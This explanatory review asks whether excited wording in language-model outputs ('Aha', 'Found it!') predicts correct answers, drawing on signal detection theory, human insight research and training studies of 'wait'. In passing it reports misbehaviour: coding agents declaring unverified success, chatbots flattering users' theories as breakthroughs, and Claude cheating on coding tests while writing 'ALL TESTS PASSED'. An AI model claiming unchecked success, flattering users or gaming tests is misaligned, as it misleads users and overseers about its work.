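# Expressions of Excitement and Discovery in Language Model Outputs as Signals of Reliability

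## What counts as an excited answer, and how can its reliability be tested?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their output often contains expressions of success such as "Aha", "Found it!" and "This is a breakthrough". A person who talks this way has usually just noticed something, but the same words from a model may not indicate that its answer is more likely to be right. Researchers have mostly studied this question indirectly, by looking at similar kinds of wording.

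Models announce discoveries at different points in a response. A model may write "Aha" partway through an algebra problem, well before it gives an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reproduces the best-known example, a line from a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek: "That's an aha moment I can flag here".

A coding assistant may put "Found the root cause!" at the top of its report on a bug. Abramov (2025), in *How to Fix Any Bug*, describes asking Claude to repair a web page that jittered when it should have scrolled. Claude changed some code and announced that the problem was solved, but the page still jittered. The same thing happened with the next few changes. According to Abramov, Claude could not see the jitter, so it had no way to tell whether a fix had worked. It got a usable test only when Abramov suggested measuring the scroll position before and after a click.

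A chatbot may also tell its user, "You may have discovered something new." *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) offers checks for the growing number of people who are told this. One of them, Allan Brooks, is suing OpenAI, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026). Such praise can be deserved. *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, in Scientific American, describes a real solution that came from ChatGPT, though the raw proof was so poor that an expert had to work out what it meant.

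### Five kinds of wording

| Kind | Examples | What the words announce |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery marker | "Aha", "Found it!", "Now I see the problem" | a sudden find or a solution |
| Reconsideration marker | "wait", "let me re-check" | a second look |
| Certainty marker | "definitely", "clearly" | high confidence |
| Hedge | "perhaps", "I think" | doubt |
| General warmth | "Great question!", "Happy to help!" | friendliness, with no claim about the answer |

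An excited answer is one that contains a discovery marker or praises an idea as a discovery. The other rows matter because most of the evidence is about them.

Expressions of discovery such as "aha" and "Found it!" close a question, so they should be counted separately from "wait", which reopens one. Yet much of the research on "aha moments" in models counts "wait". *DeepSeek-R1* identifies its model's aha moment by a sudden rise in the word, and *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) also works from cues such as "Wait...". If answers containing "wait" turn out to be wrong more often, the reason may be that models write it when they are already struggling, and we could not infer from this how reliable answers containing "Found it!" are.

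Counting words like "wait" also overcounts insights. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 400 rebuses, puzzles that encode a phrase in pictures and the placement of letters. They first collected every candidate insight, meaning any moment when a model wrote "wait" or "reconsider", a check failed, or the answer changed. They then kept only those where the model had an earlier position, something identifiable triggered a change, the change affected the core of the reasoning, and the model tied the change to evidence in the puzzle. Depending on the model, between 14.7% and 67.2% of candidates met these criteria.

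Labels in the literature can also mislead. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) reports that "insight" words are more common in incorrect reasoning, but this category includes "think" and "believe" as well as "I realize". In the table above, "I think" is a hedge and only "I realize" comes close to a discovery marker, so the finding is not direct evidence about excitement. The words associated with correct reasoning were "because" and "therefore", which fit none of the table's five rows.

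A word list can miss excitement altogether. For example, "Aha! Found it!" would score zero under the method in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which counts certainty markers. The method matches whole words such as "clearly", "obviously" and "definitely", and drops a match if "not" or another negation appears in the three preceding words.

Certainty markers and hedges also differ from "aha" in that they indicate a probability, although a very rough one. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. A reader has to infer a probability from "aha" because the word doesn't state one.

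### Where the wording sits, and what shapes it

Many current models write out step-by-step work, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A model that writes "Aha" in the trace can still change course, but by the time it writes "Fixed!" in the final answer, the work is over.

Developers also train the trace and the final answer differently. In preference training, people or a model pick the better of two answers to the same request. A reward model learns to predict those picks and scores new answers. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers built 66,000 such pairs. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear margin. Their helpfulness score covered only the final summary. An excited phrase in a final answer may therefore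 partly reflect what judges like, while one in a trace may have a different origin.

Premature closure means ending the search for alternatives once an explanation seems satisfactory but before anyone has tested it. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) describes a version of this on Japanese riddles, where a model settles on a wrong reinterpretation and treats it as the solution. Unearned excitement is excited wording that isn't supported by any check or evidence available to the model. *Strained Coherence* (2026) describes a similar problem, which it calls "unverified success claims." In one case, a coding agent declared its task complete and stopped, and two tests then failed because of a naming mismatch it had never checked.

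An answer can be correct even when its excitement is unearned, since an unchecked guess may be right. Checking doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because the check itself may be bad. Abramov warns, for example, that a simplified test can capture an unrelated problem that looks similar, which makes a good fix appear to fail. Studies that score excitement against correctness therefore measure something different from studies that score it against prior checking.

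### When wording is a signal

The habits readers bring from human conversation may not carry over to models. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compared reasoning traces from people and models and found that right and wrong traces differed more in people than in models. People's failed attempts were less coherent and more self-aware, while a model's can read smoothly throughout.

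A marker of excitement can signal correctness only if it appears at different rates in right and wrong answers. The hit rate is the share of right answers that contain the marker, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that contain it. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

In an invented set of 1,000 answers, 600 are right and 400 are wrong. Excited wording appears in 300 of the right answers and 200 of the wrong ones. Of the 500 excited answers, 60% are right, the same share as among the plain answers and the whole set. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 50%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the wording gives no information about whether an answer is right.

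If the excited wording appears in the same 300 right answers but in only 80 wrong ones, the false-alarm rate falls to 20% and the likelihood ratio rises to 2.5. An excited answer is then right 79% of the time (300 of 380), and a plain one 48% of the time (300 of 620).

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how observers pick out faint signals, splits this performance into two numbers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

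d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(20%) is about −0.84 and z(80%) is about +0.84. The sensitivity, d', measures how well the marker separates right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures how readily the model uses the marker, and a positive value means that it does so sparingly. Both formulas assume that the evidence behind right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, an assumption made for convenience that is not known to hold for a word like "Aha".

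The table adds two more invented models to the two cases above.

| Excited wording | Right answers with it (of 600) | Wrong answers with it (of 400) | Likelihood ratio | Excited answers that are right | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 300 | 200 | 1.0 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Sparing | 300 | 80 | 2.5 | 79% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Lavish | 480 | 200 | 1.6 | 71% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Reversed | 150 | 200 | 0.5 | 43% | −0.67 | 0.34 |

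The sparing and lavish models separate right from wrong equally well and differ only in how readily they express excitement, so a single "Found it!" from the sparing model is stronger evidence that its answer is right. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. Two small models had nearly equal accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, even though one rarely called the tool when it should have and the other called it on most examples, whether or not it was needed.

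The reversed model is informative as well. Its excitement is a warning, and a reader who knew that could use it.

An answer can remain improbable even after a good signal, because the likelihood ratio only multiplies the prior odds. In the sparing case, the odds start at 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1, and multiplying by 2.5 raises them to 3.75 to 1, or 79%. If 1,000 people instead bring a chatbot a theory and 10 of the theories are real breakthroughs, then at the same two rates the chatbot gives excited answers to 5 of the real ones and 198 of the others. About 2.5% of the theories it praises are real. The amateur with the 60-year-old problem and the many people eggsyntax has in mind could all have received equally informative praise.

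Discovery markers can be rare, and if none of the wrong answers contains one, z becomes infinite. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a standard correction for this (the usual version adds half a case to each count and one to each total), but a d' based on a handful of cases is still unreliable. Question difficulty can also distort the result. If a model writes "Aha" mostly on easy questions, the word will be associated with correct answers across a whole test but won't help choose between two answers to the same question. Comparing repeated answers to each question separately would reveal this.

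The rates also depend on the setting. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models under different pretexts, such as an employee who wants to impress the boss or a suspect under interrogation. They scored how well certainty markers and hedges matched right and wrong answers. The match varied drastically between pretexts, and across their tests it ranged from perfect to reversed.

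Calibration is different from sensitivity. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 45 in 100 of the answers it gives with 45% confidence should be correct. A model that attached "60% sure" to every one of the 1,000 answers above would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence wouldn't help anyone tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

### Prediction, influence and self-report

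These calculations test only whether excited wording correlates with correctness. This is easy to confuse with whether writing the words changes what the model does next, or whether the words convey something about the model's internal state, but the three questions can have different answers.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, show that statements can influence an outcome while barely predicting it, although they studied false statements in reasoning traces, not excited ones. They followed 400 attempts by coding agents to resolve software issues. At least one faulty claim about the task appeared in 96.7% of successful attempts and, calculated from their totals, about 99% of failed ones. The presence of a faulty claim is therefore almost useless for predicting failure (the likelihood ratio is barely above 1). But they also traced 127 of the 188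 incorrect patches to particular faulty claims. When they corrected such a claim just before the agent submitted its work, the agent fixed the linked defect in 89% of cases. Similarly, a "Found it!" might do no harm in most traces but determine the outcome in a few.

An announcement of discovery can influence what a model writes next because the model's own words become part of the text it continues from. Testing for this influence requires stopping the trace at some point, inserting or deleting the announcement, letting the model continue from both versions, and comparing the results. The closest evidence on wording concerns hedges and certainty markers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) inserted words such as "possibly" and "certainly" into factual statements and measured the confidence that models assigned to them. "Possibly" tended to improve calibration, but the effects of inserted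 wording were inconsistent overall. Researchers chose and inserted those words, so the results may not apply to a model that announces a discovery during its own work.

Self-report is the hardest of the three to settle, but a reader who only wants to know whether to trust an answer doesn't need to settle it. If a coding agent writes "Found it!" mostly after a test has passed, the phrase will predict working code whatever is happening inside the model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts and influence its output, though they don't claim that the model feels anything. In one experiment, they gave the model coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function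 in a large language model*, the model cheated more when the researchers turned the "calm" pattern down, and it wrote lines such as "YES! ALL TESTS PASSED!" Turning the "desperate" pattern up raised cheating just as much, but the text sometimes stayed composed and methodical, so plain wording does not show that the internal pattern is absent.

Researchers disagree about whether models can report their own states at all. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) planted representations of known concepts in models' internal activity and asked the models about it. The models sometimes noticed and named the concept, but the ability was highly unreliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such reports may reflect only that something is unusual, which would fall short of self-monitoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed.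 In one test, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' stated judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

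## Does a feeling of sudden insight predict correct answers in people?

Readers who trust a model's "Aha" are applying a habit from human conversation, so it helps to know how well that habit works with people. Psychologists use "insight" to mean the experience of a solution that arrives suddenly and seems obviously right. Their experiments record whether solvers report this feeling, the human counterpart of a discovery marker, and don't score what solvers say aloud. On short puzzles, answers that come with the feeling are right more often than other answers, but experimenters can also produce the feeling for wrong answers quite easily.

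### How psychologists measure insight

A typical puzzle is the compound remote associate, in which the solver sees three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and looks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("apple"). Other studies use anagrams, rebuses, or videos of magic tricks that the solver has to explain. After each answer, solvers report whether it came suddenly or step by step, or rate how strong the "Aha" was.

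The instructions people get for reporting insight can affect the results. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, told people that in an Aha moment they would feel fairly confident of the solution without having to check it. That wording partly builds in a link between insight and certainty.

An older method asks solvers to rate repeatedly how "warm" they are, meaning how close they feel to the solution. A sudden jump in warmth counts as insight. Danek and Wiley report that Janet Metcalfe found such a jump before 76% of correct solutions and 52% of incorrect ones. A jump was therefore about 1.5 times as likely before a correct solution as before an incorrect one, which makes it a weak signal of correctness. Laukkonen and Tangen (2018), in *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, found little agreement between warmth ratings and self-reports, so the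 two methods may measure different things. They recommended a third method, in which solvers squeeze a grip sensor when they feel an insight.

### Evidence that the feeling predicts accuracy

The best-known result comes from Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*. They ran four experiments, each with its own type of puzzle. According to Otto, in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, a release from Drexel University, participants worked through 50 to 180 puzzles and had 15 or 16 seconds for each. They pressed a button when they had an answer, gave it, and then said whether it had come through insight or analysis. Sudden answers were right more often in all four experiments. The word-puzzle experiment had 38 participants, according to Scientific American's *Can You Trust a Eureka Moment?*

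*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* (2021) made the same comparison with about 430 people. It used remote associates and two other tasks, TriBond and LocBond, in which one answer has to fit several clues.

| Study | Task | Sudden answers that were right | Step-by-step answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Word puzzles | 94% | 78% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Visual puzzles | 78% | 42% |
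| *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* | Remote associates | 63% | 38% |
| *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* | TriBond | 38% | 19% |
| *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* | LocBond | 63% | 34% |

Salvi's two gaps differ in size (16 and 36 percentage points), but in both cases the odds of being right were between four and five times as high for sudden answers. In the TriBond row, answers that came with a feeling of insight were twice as likely to be right, but most of them were still wrong.

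Salvi and colleagues explain the advantage by proposing that insight comes from unconscious processing, which produces either a complete solution or nothing, while a person reasoning consciously can stop early and guess. The timing data fit this explanation. Otto reports that 34% of the word-puzzle answers given in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier answers, and that most of the late errors came from analysis.

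If guessing produces much of the gap, though, the comparison may overstate insight's advantage. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022), in *Insight with stumpers*, point out that nobody can choose to solve a puzzle by insight. Everyone starts by working at it. A person who gets nowhere either guesses, which usually counts as a wrong analytic answer, or runs out of time, which removes the trial from the accuracy figures. Failed attempts therefore lower the score for analysis but rarely the score for insight. The correlation survives this objection, but "sudden answers beat careful ones" is a poor summary of it because some of the analytic answers were guesses.

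Another weakness of self-reports is that solvers give them after they have had a moment to look over the answer. The grip sensor avoids this problem. *Getting a grip on insight* (Laukkonen, Ingledew and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment that found a strong positive relationship between Aha moments and accuracy on problems that demand implicit processing, or work outside awareness. People also unintentionally expressed the feeling through their grip, which further predicted accuracy. This makes it less likely that people only report an "Aha" once they have checked the answer and liked it.

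How well insight predicts accuracy depends heavily on the kind of problem. According to *The Eureka Heuristic* (Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen, 2018), there is little or no link for problems that people work out step by step, such as 46 × 83. The link is also weak when a problem has no single right answer. In *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026), 100 people attempted 30 word puzzles called remote associates and suggested creative uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box, and two independent raters scored the creativity of each idea. The strength of the insight accounted for 35% of the variation in accuracy on the puzzles but only 3% of the variation in the raters' scores. People's own ratings of their ideas rose with the feeling more than three times as steeply as the raters' did. The 35% may be slightly too high, because people were told to guess when they didn't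 know the word, and guesses seldom feel like insights.

McGuinness and colleagues also reanalysed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their most creative idea each evening for two weeks. Six months later, the participants rated the same ideas again. The writers' ratings of their Aha ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59 on a seven-point scale, while the physicists' rose from 3.98 to 4.45. This pattern matches the laboratory result, but the participants were the only judges of their ideas, and the two professions differ in many ways besides the kind of problem they work on.

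Danek and Salvi (2020) make the strongest claim for the feeling in *Moment of truth: why Aha! Experiences are correct*, arguing that people who announce an idea with the enthusiasm of Archimedes are more likely to be right. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau describe the reasoning behind this claim. Only a right answer makes all the parts of a problem fit together as a whole, or a "good gestalt", so only a right answer should produce the full feeling. But in the data that Danek and Salvi combined, more than 20% of the insights about magic tricks and line drawings were wrong. Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues (2019), in *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*, add that researchers developed many of these puzzles precisely because solving them produces an Aha. A strong correlation between the feeling and correct answers is therefore expected on such puzzles, and it reveals little about business ideas or religious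 revelations.

### False insights

Danek and Wiley showed 70 students videos of magic tricks and asked how each was done. The students gave 654 right solutions and 1,124 wrong ones. They rated their feeling of Aha for each solution from 0 to 100, without learning whether it was right. The ratings averaged 66.5 for right solutions and 52.3 for wrong ones, but 417 of the wrong solutions (37%) were rated above the average for right ones.

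Those figures allow a rough estimate of how well a strong Aha predicted a right solution. If about half of the right solutions scored above the average for right solutions, then about 327 right and 417 wrong solutions scored above it. A strong Aha would therefore have raised the chance of being right from 37% to about 44%, which is still less than half. Some of the "wrong" solutions were only missing a key element, so a few of the false insights may have been partly right.

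High Aha ratings went with pleasure, suddenness and certainty whether the solution was right or wrong. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau tried to separate certainty from correctness by using riddles that allow plausible wrong answers. In one, a driver with no headlights easily sees a brown cow lying in the road, although the streetlights are off and there is no moon. The answer is that it is daytime. They ran two studies, with 148 and 147 people, and removed the sentence about confidence from the usual Aha instructions. In both studies, right answers received higher Aha ratings than wrong ones, averaging about 45 against 26 out of 100. However, when certainty and correctness were in the same statistical model, the standardised effect of certainty on the Aha rating was 0.59 in the first study and 0.64 in the second, while that of correctness was only 0.09 in each.

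People were also more certain when they were right, so the Aha did carry information about correctness, but it added little to what their certainty already indicated. A human "Aha" works much like the certainty markers discussed in the previous section. In the second study, people who learned that their answer was right also raised their rating of the Aha they had felt beforehand, from 44.5 to 50.5.

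Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced false insights in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*. In the first of two experiments, 150 students studied lists of ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solved four anagrams. One was a lure, arranged to look like "gardener" although its letters spelled "endanger". Students reported an Aha for a wrong answer on 37% of the lures and on 7% to 9% of the other anagrams.

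The students solved only about 15% of the lures correctly. Even if every correct solution came with an Aha, at most 29% of the Ahas on lures were right. The feeling was therefore a very bad signal of correctness on lures, although it was useful for the same students on ordinary anagrams.

A second experiment, with another 150 people, tested the related word list and the misleading arrangement separately and together. People had false insights on 24% of lures with both, 12% with the word list alone, 7% with the arrangement alone, and 9% with neither. The differences among the last three rates could be due to chance. False insights felt slightly weaker than true ones, averaging 5.8 against 6.1 out of 10 in the first experiment and 5.4 against 6.1 in the second, but a gap that small would be of little help to someone deciding whether to trust a single idea.

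In Grimmer's experiments, the feeling of insight was about the answer it accompanied. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested whether solving an anagram affects how true a claim seems, even though the solution gives no evidence for the claim. They showed 300 people factual claims with one word scrambled, such as a claim that "kgraaoosn" (kangaroos) keep growing until they die, and asked how true each claim was. People who had solved the anagram gave higher truth ratings even when the claim was false, and the effect was strongest when they had felt an Aha.

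*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with 3,000 people, found the same effect for broader beliefs, such as "people's core qualities are fixed". A further experiment suggested that the Aha moment has to coincide with the statement to have this effect, but the deciding statistical test was not significant.

### The Eureka heuristic

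Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen explain both sets of results by proposing a "Eureka heuristic", a mental shortcut that usually works. In their account, a person builds up knowledge and beliefs, much of it implicit. When the person faces a problem, the mind combines this material outside awareness and eventually produces a possible solution. The better the solution fits what the person already knows, the stronger the Aha, and the person takes a stronger feeling as a sign of a better idea. This saves them from reviewing all the evidence, most of which they can't inspect anyway.

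If the feeling of insight summarises how well an answer fits what a person already knows, it should be accurate when that knowledge is good. English speakers know well which English words go together, so their feelings of insight on remote associates problems are usually right. The feeling should mislead when the knowledge is poor, as with students who know nothing about stage magic, or when someone has manipulated that knowledge, as Grimmer did. It should give no extra information about whether an answer is right on a multiplication problem, where the solver can see every step.

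False beliefs can feel like insights. In an extreme case, the mathematician John Nash, who had schizophrenia, was asked why he believed that aliens were recruiting him, and he answered that these ideas "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did". Laukkonen and colleagues call it the insight fallacy to conclude that an idea is true solely because it came with an Aha feeling.

In Grimmer's experiment, the researchers altered the relevant knowledge first and predicted which anagrams would produce false insights. This is good evidence against the worry that the theory could excuse any result by blaming every false insight on bad knowledge. The kangaroo result is harder for the theory to explain. The solution to the anagram did fit what people knew, but they then attached the feeling of insight to the wrong thing. Fit alone can't explain that error, so the theory also needs its claim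 that people interpret their feelings and sometimes mistake their source.

Topolinski and Reber offer a rival account, in which the feeling reflects fluency, the ease with which the mind handles a solution. Webb and colleagues describe a finding that people judged a solution more truthful when it appeared sooner after the problem, which changes how easy the solution is to process but not how well it fits. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that ease doesn't explain why some insights are so much more intense than others. Both accounts could be partly right, and the experiments here don't distinguish between them.

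### Reward, understanding and clarity

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist and philosopher, argued in *Explanation as Orgasm* (1998) that explaining things is a drive with its own reward. She suggested that the pleasure of an "aha" moment motivates people, especially young children, to build causal theories of the world, much as sexual pleasure motivates animals to mate even though most sex doesn't produce offspring. Natural selection would favour such a reward if the theories were accurate often enough.

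If this argument is right, the feeling is reliable over a lifetime of learning, but any particular "aha" could still be wrong. The reward could also be useful when the idea is bad, as long as the person keeps working and discovers the problem. The diaries fit this reading, since writers and physicists reported more inspiration on days when they had an "aha". But inspired people may just have more of these moments, and the writers' ideas still came to seem somewhat less impressive.

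J. D. Trout was more sceptical, arguing in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that the sense of having understood something often comes from overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once one knows it. For Trout, a good explanation is an accurate one, whether or not it satisfies anyone. The priming and kangaroo experiments support Trout's premise that the feeling can come from sources unrelated to truth, but the word puzzles show that it is still informative in some settings. However, Trout was writing about scientific theories, which people can't test in two seconds the way a solver can test "apple" against "crab", "pine" and "sauce".

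C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people use a sense of clarity as a cue to stop investigating, because they don't have time to investigate everything. Confusion prompts them to keep thinking. Anyone who can manufacture that sense of clarity can therefore end an investigation early, and Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories and bureaucratic metrics.

Some evidence suggests that insight makes people hold on to an answer. In one 2024 experiment, participants compared their own solutions with the correct ones and sometimes marked a wrong solution as right. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* reports that the average Aha rating was 3.29 in those cases and 2.44 when people made no such error. The feeling may have made them stubborn, or their answers may have been close enough to the official one that it was reasonable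 both to feel an Aha and to mark them as right. None of these experiments tested Nguyen's claim directly, which would require inducing the feeling in some people at random and counting how often they went on to check their answers.

### When the feeling is informative

A person's Aha is a useful signal when it depends on the process that found the answer. When someone thinks of "apple", the associations that bring the word to mind also make it fit the three clues, so the feeling and the answer's correctness have a common source. In the kangaroo experiment they had different sources, so the feeling was no evidence of whether the claim was true.

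Grimmer's lures show that this dependence isn't enough. The feeling did come from the search that produced "gardener", but the word list had already biased that search toward a wrong answer. For the feeling to predict correct answers, the process behind it must also tend to reach right answers on that kind of problem.

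## Where do models get words such as "aha" and "wait"?

If a person's "aha" is informative only when it depends on the process that found the answer, it matters how a model came to write the word. Training that rewards right answers might have taught the model to write "aha" or "wait" at useful moments. The model might also have picked up the words from text in which someone else used them. Researchers have argued about this since January 2025, mostly by counting uses of "wait", which signals reconsideration, and the evidence on "aha" is only a handful of examples.

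### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero episode

The argument began with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained before its public model R1. The developers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had learned to continue text but had not been trained as an assistant. They gave it maths, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward for being correct and for following a set format. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

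This method, called reinforcement learning, in this case rewarded whole answers. Every successful answer containing a word such as "wait" therefore made the model more likely to use that word again, whether or not the word had helped.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Partway through, the model was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides, rearranged the result, and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and a line about an "aha moment" before going back to the first step. The model used "aha" here when it began rechecking its work, not when it found a solution.

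*DeepSeek-R1* presents this passage as evidence that the developers supplied only "the right incentives" and the model developed its problem-solving strategies, including rethinking, by itself. The word counts seem to support this. Three experts listed ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check", and their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

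The answers were also getting longer, which could inflate these counts. At about step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum length of an answer, and the average length jumped. In a separate test on 500 maths questions, correct answers averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. Length alone could produce a five- to sevenfold rise in common words like "but". It is a poor explanation for the rise of "wait", which the model went from almost never using to using often.

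### "Aha" in the base model

The eightfold figure comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, March 2025), the first serious challenge to DeepSeek's account. The researchers looked at what DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero started from, wrote before any reinforcement learning. In one answer it wrote "Aha! I can use this" and went on to a trigonometric identity. In another it broke off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The first is a real discovery marker because it introduces something the model then uses.

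Reinforcement learning therefore didn't have to introduce either word, but the examples don't show how common the words were. Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their keyword count because it produced too many false positives, and "aha" wasn't on their list either. They counted phrases such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "double-check", and accepted a case only if a second model also classified the answer as showing self-reflection. Model families tended to use different phrases (Llama models often wrote "think again"), and Liu and colleagues suspect this is due to differences in training text.

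Training data is a possible source of words such as "aha" and "wait". *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some of the web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the maths and code in the data had exposed the model to a large amount of step-by-step reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether answers with self-reflection were more accurate. They took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers that contained self-reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Because they compared answers to the same question, the result can't be due to the model reflecting more on hard questions. However, the test covered expressions of reconsideration, not of discovery.

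Models can also correct mistakes well before they habitually write "wait". *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, tested 40 partly trained versions of OLMo-2, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. The researchers planted errors in worked solutions, added "Wait," at the end, and let the model continue. Across six sets of tasks, 231 of the 240 combinations of task and model version produced at least one successful correction. When the errors were the model's own, the figure was 154 of 240. At least one correction is a lenient criterion, but the results are evidence that partly trained models can correct mistakes. They don't show where the word "wait" comes from, because the researchers added it themselves. Models also corrected some errors without the added word, and without mentioning a mistake.

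### Where the conversational tone comes from

Most people who have read a DeepSeek trace have read one from R1, not R1-Zero, and the developers partly designed R1's tone. Before R1's reinforcement learning, they collected correct traces from R1-Zero and had people rewrite them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces to match, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 wrote "I" more often. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the developers chose this style because users find it more engaging. It also warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than is warranted, and attributes the vivid reasoning mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

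*Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared four small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output with ordinary assistant models of similar size. Fine-tuning means further training on chosen examples, and DeepSeek used about 800,000, mostly reasoning traces. On logic and arithmetic puzzles, the fine-tuned models often began sentences with "Wait", "Hmm", "Okay" or "Alright", while the ordinary models used words such as "First", "Determine" and "According" more often. The fine-tuned models also wrote "I" more than "we", which Yang and colleagues took to suggest greater self-awareness. A simpler explanation, based on DeepSeek's account, is that the models copied a style that people had written into the examples.

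Yang and colleagues call the fine-tuned models "aha models", although none of those typical openings expresses discovery. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) likewise describes the aha moment as the ability to reconsider, often signalled by "wait" or "alternatively".

### Tracing "wait" through training

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to find out when models began writing "wait". They measured how often 120 models wrote it per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) while solving maths problems. They also tested earlier versions of the models where developers had released them.

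Eighteen of the models were trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, starting directly from a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 still used "wait" less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Part of that gain came from the prompt format, which suited the base model badly. In the runs that Kou and colleagues both trained themselves and checked for substitutes, "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace "wait".

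The exception was a model built on Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was already latent in the base model, whose training data included extra reasoning and synthetic text, but they couldn't confirm that the data included reasoning traces.

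Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, by contrast, introduced the word in 13 of the 14 models whose base model lacked it. The median rate across the group was 3.54 per 1,000 tokens. The remaining model mostly opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps".

OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, gives the clearest timeline. Its 7-billion-parameter version wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens throughout its main training. The rate jumped to 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully selected data and, for OLMo-3, included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the finished base model (a version called RL-Zero) then raised the rate from about 5 to about 12.7. A panel of human experts read 27 of the "waits" from after mid-training and judged only 15 to be reflective.

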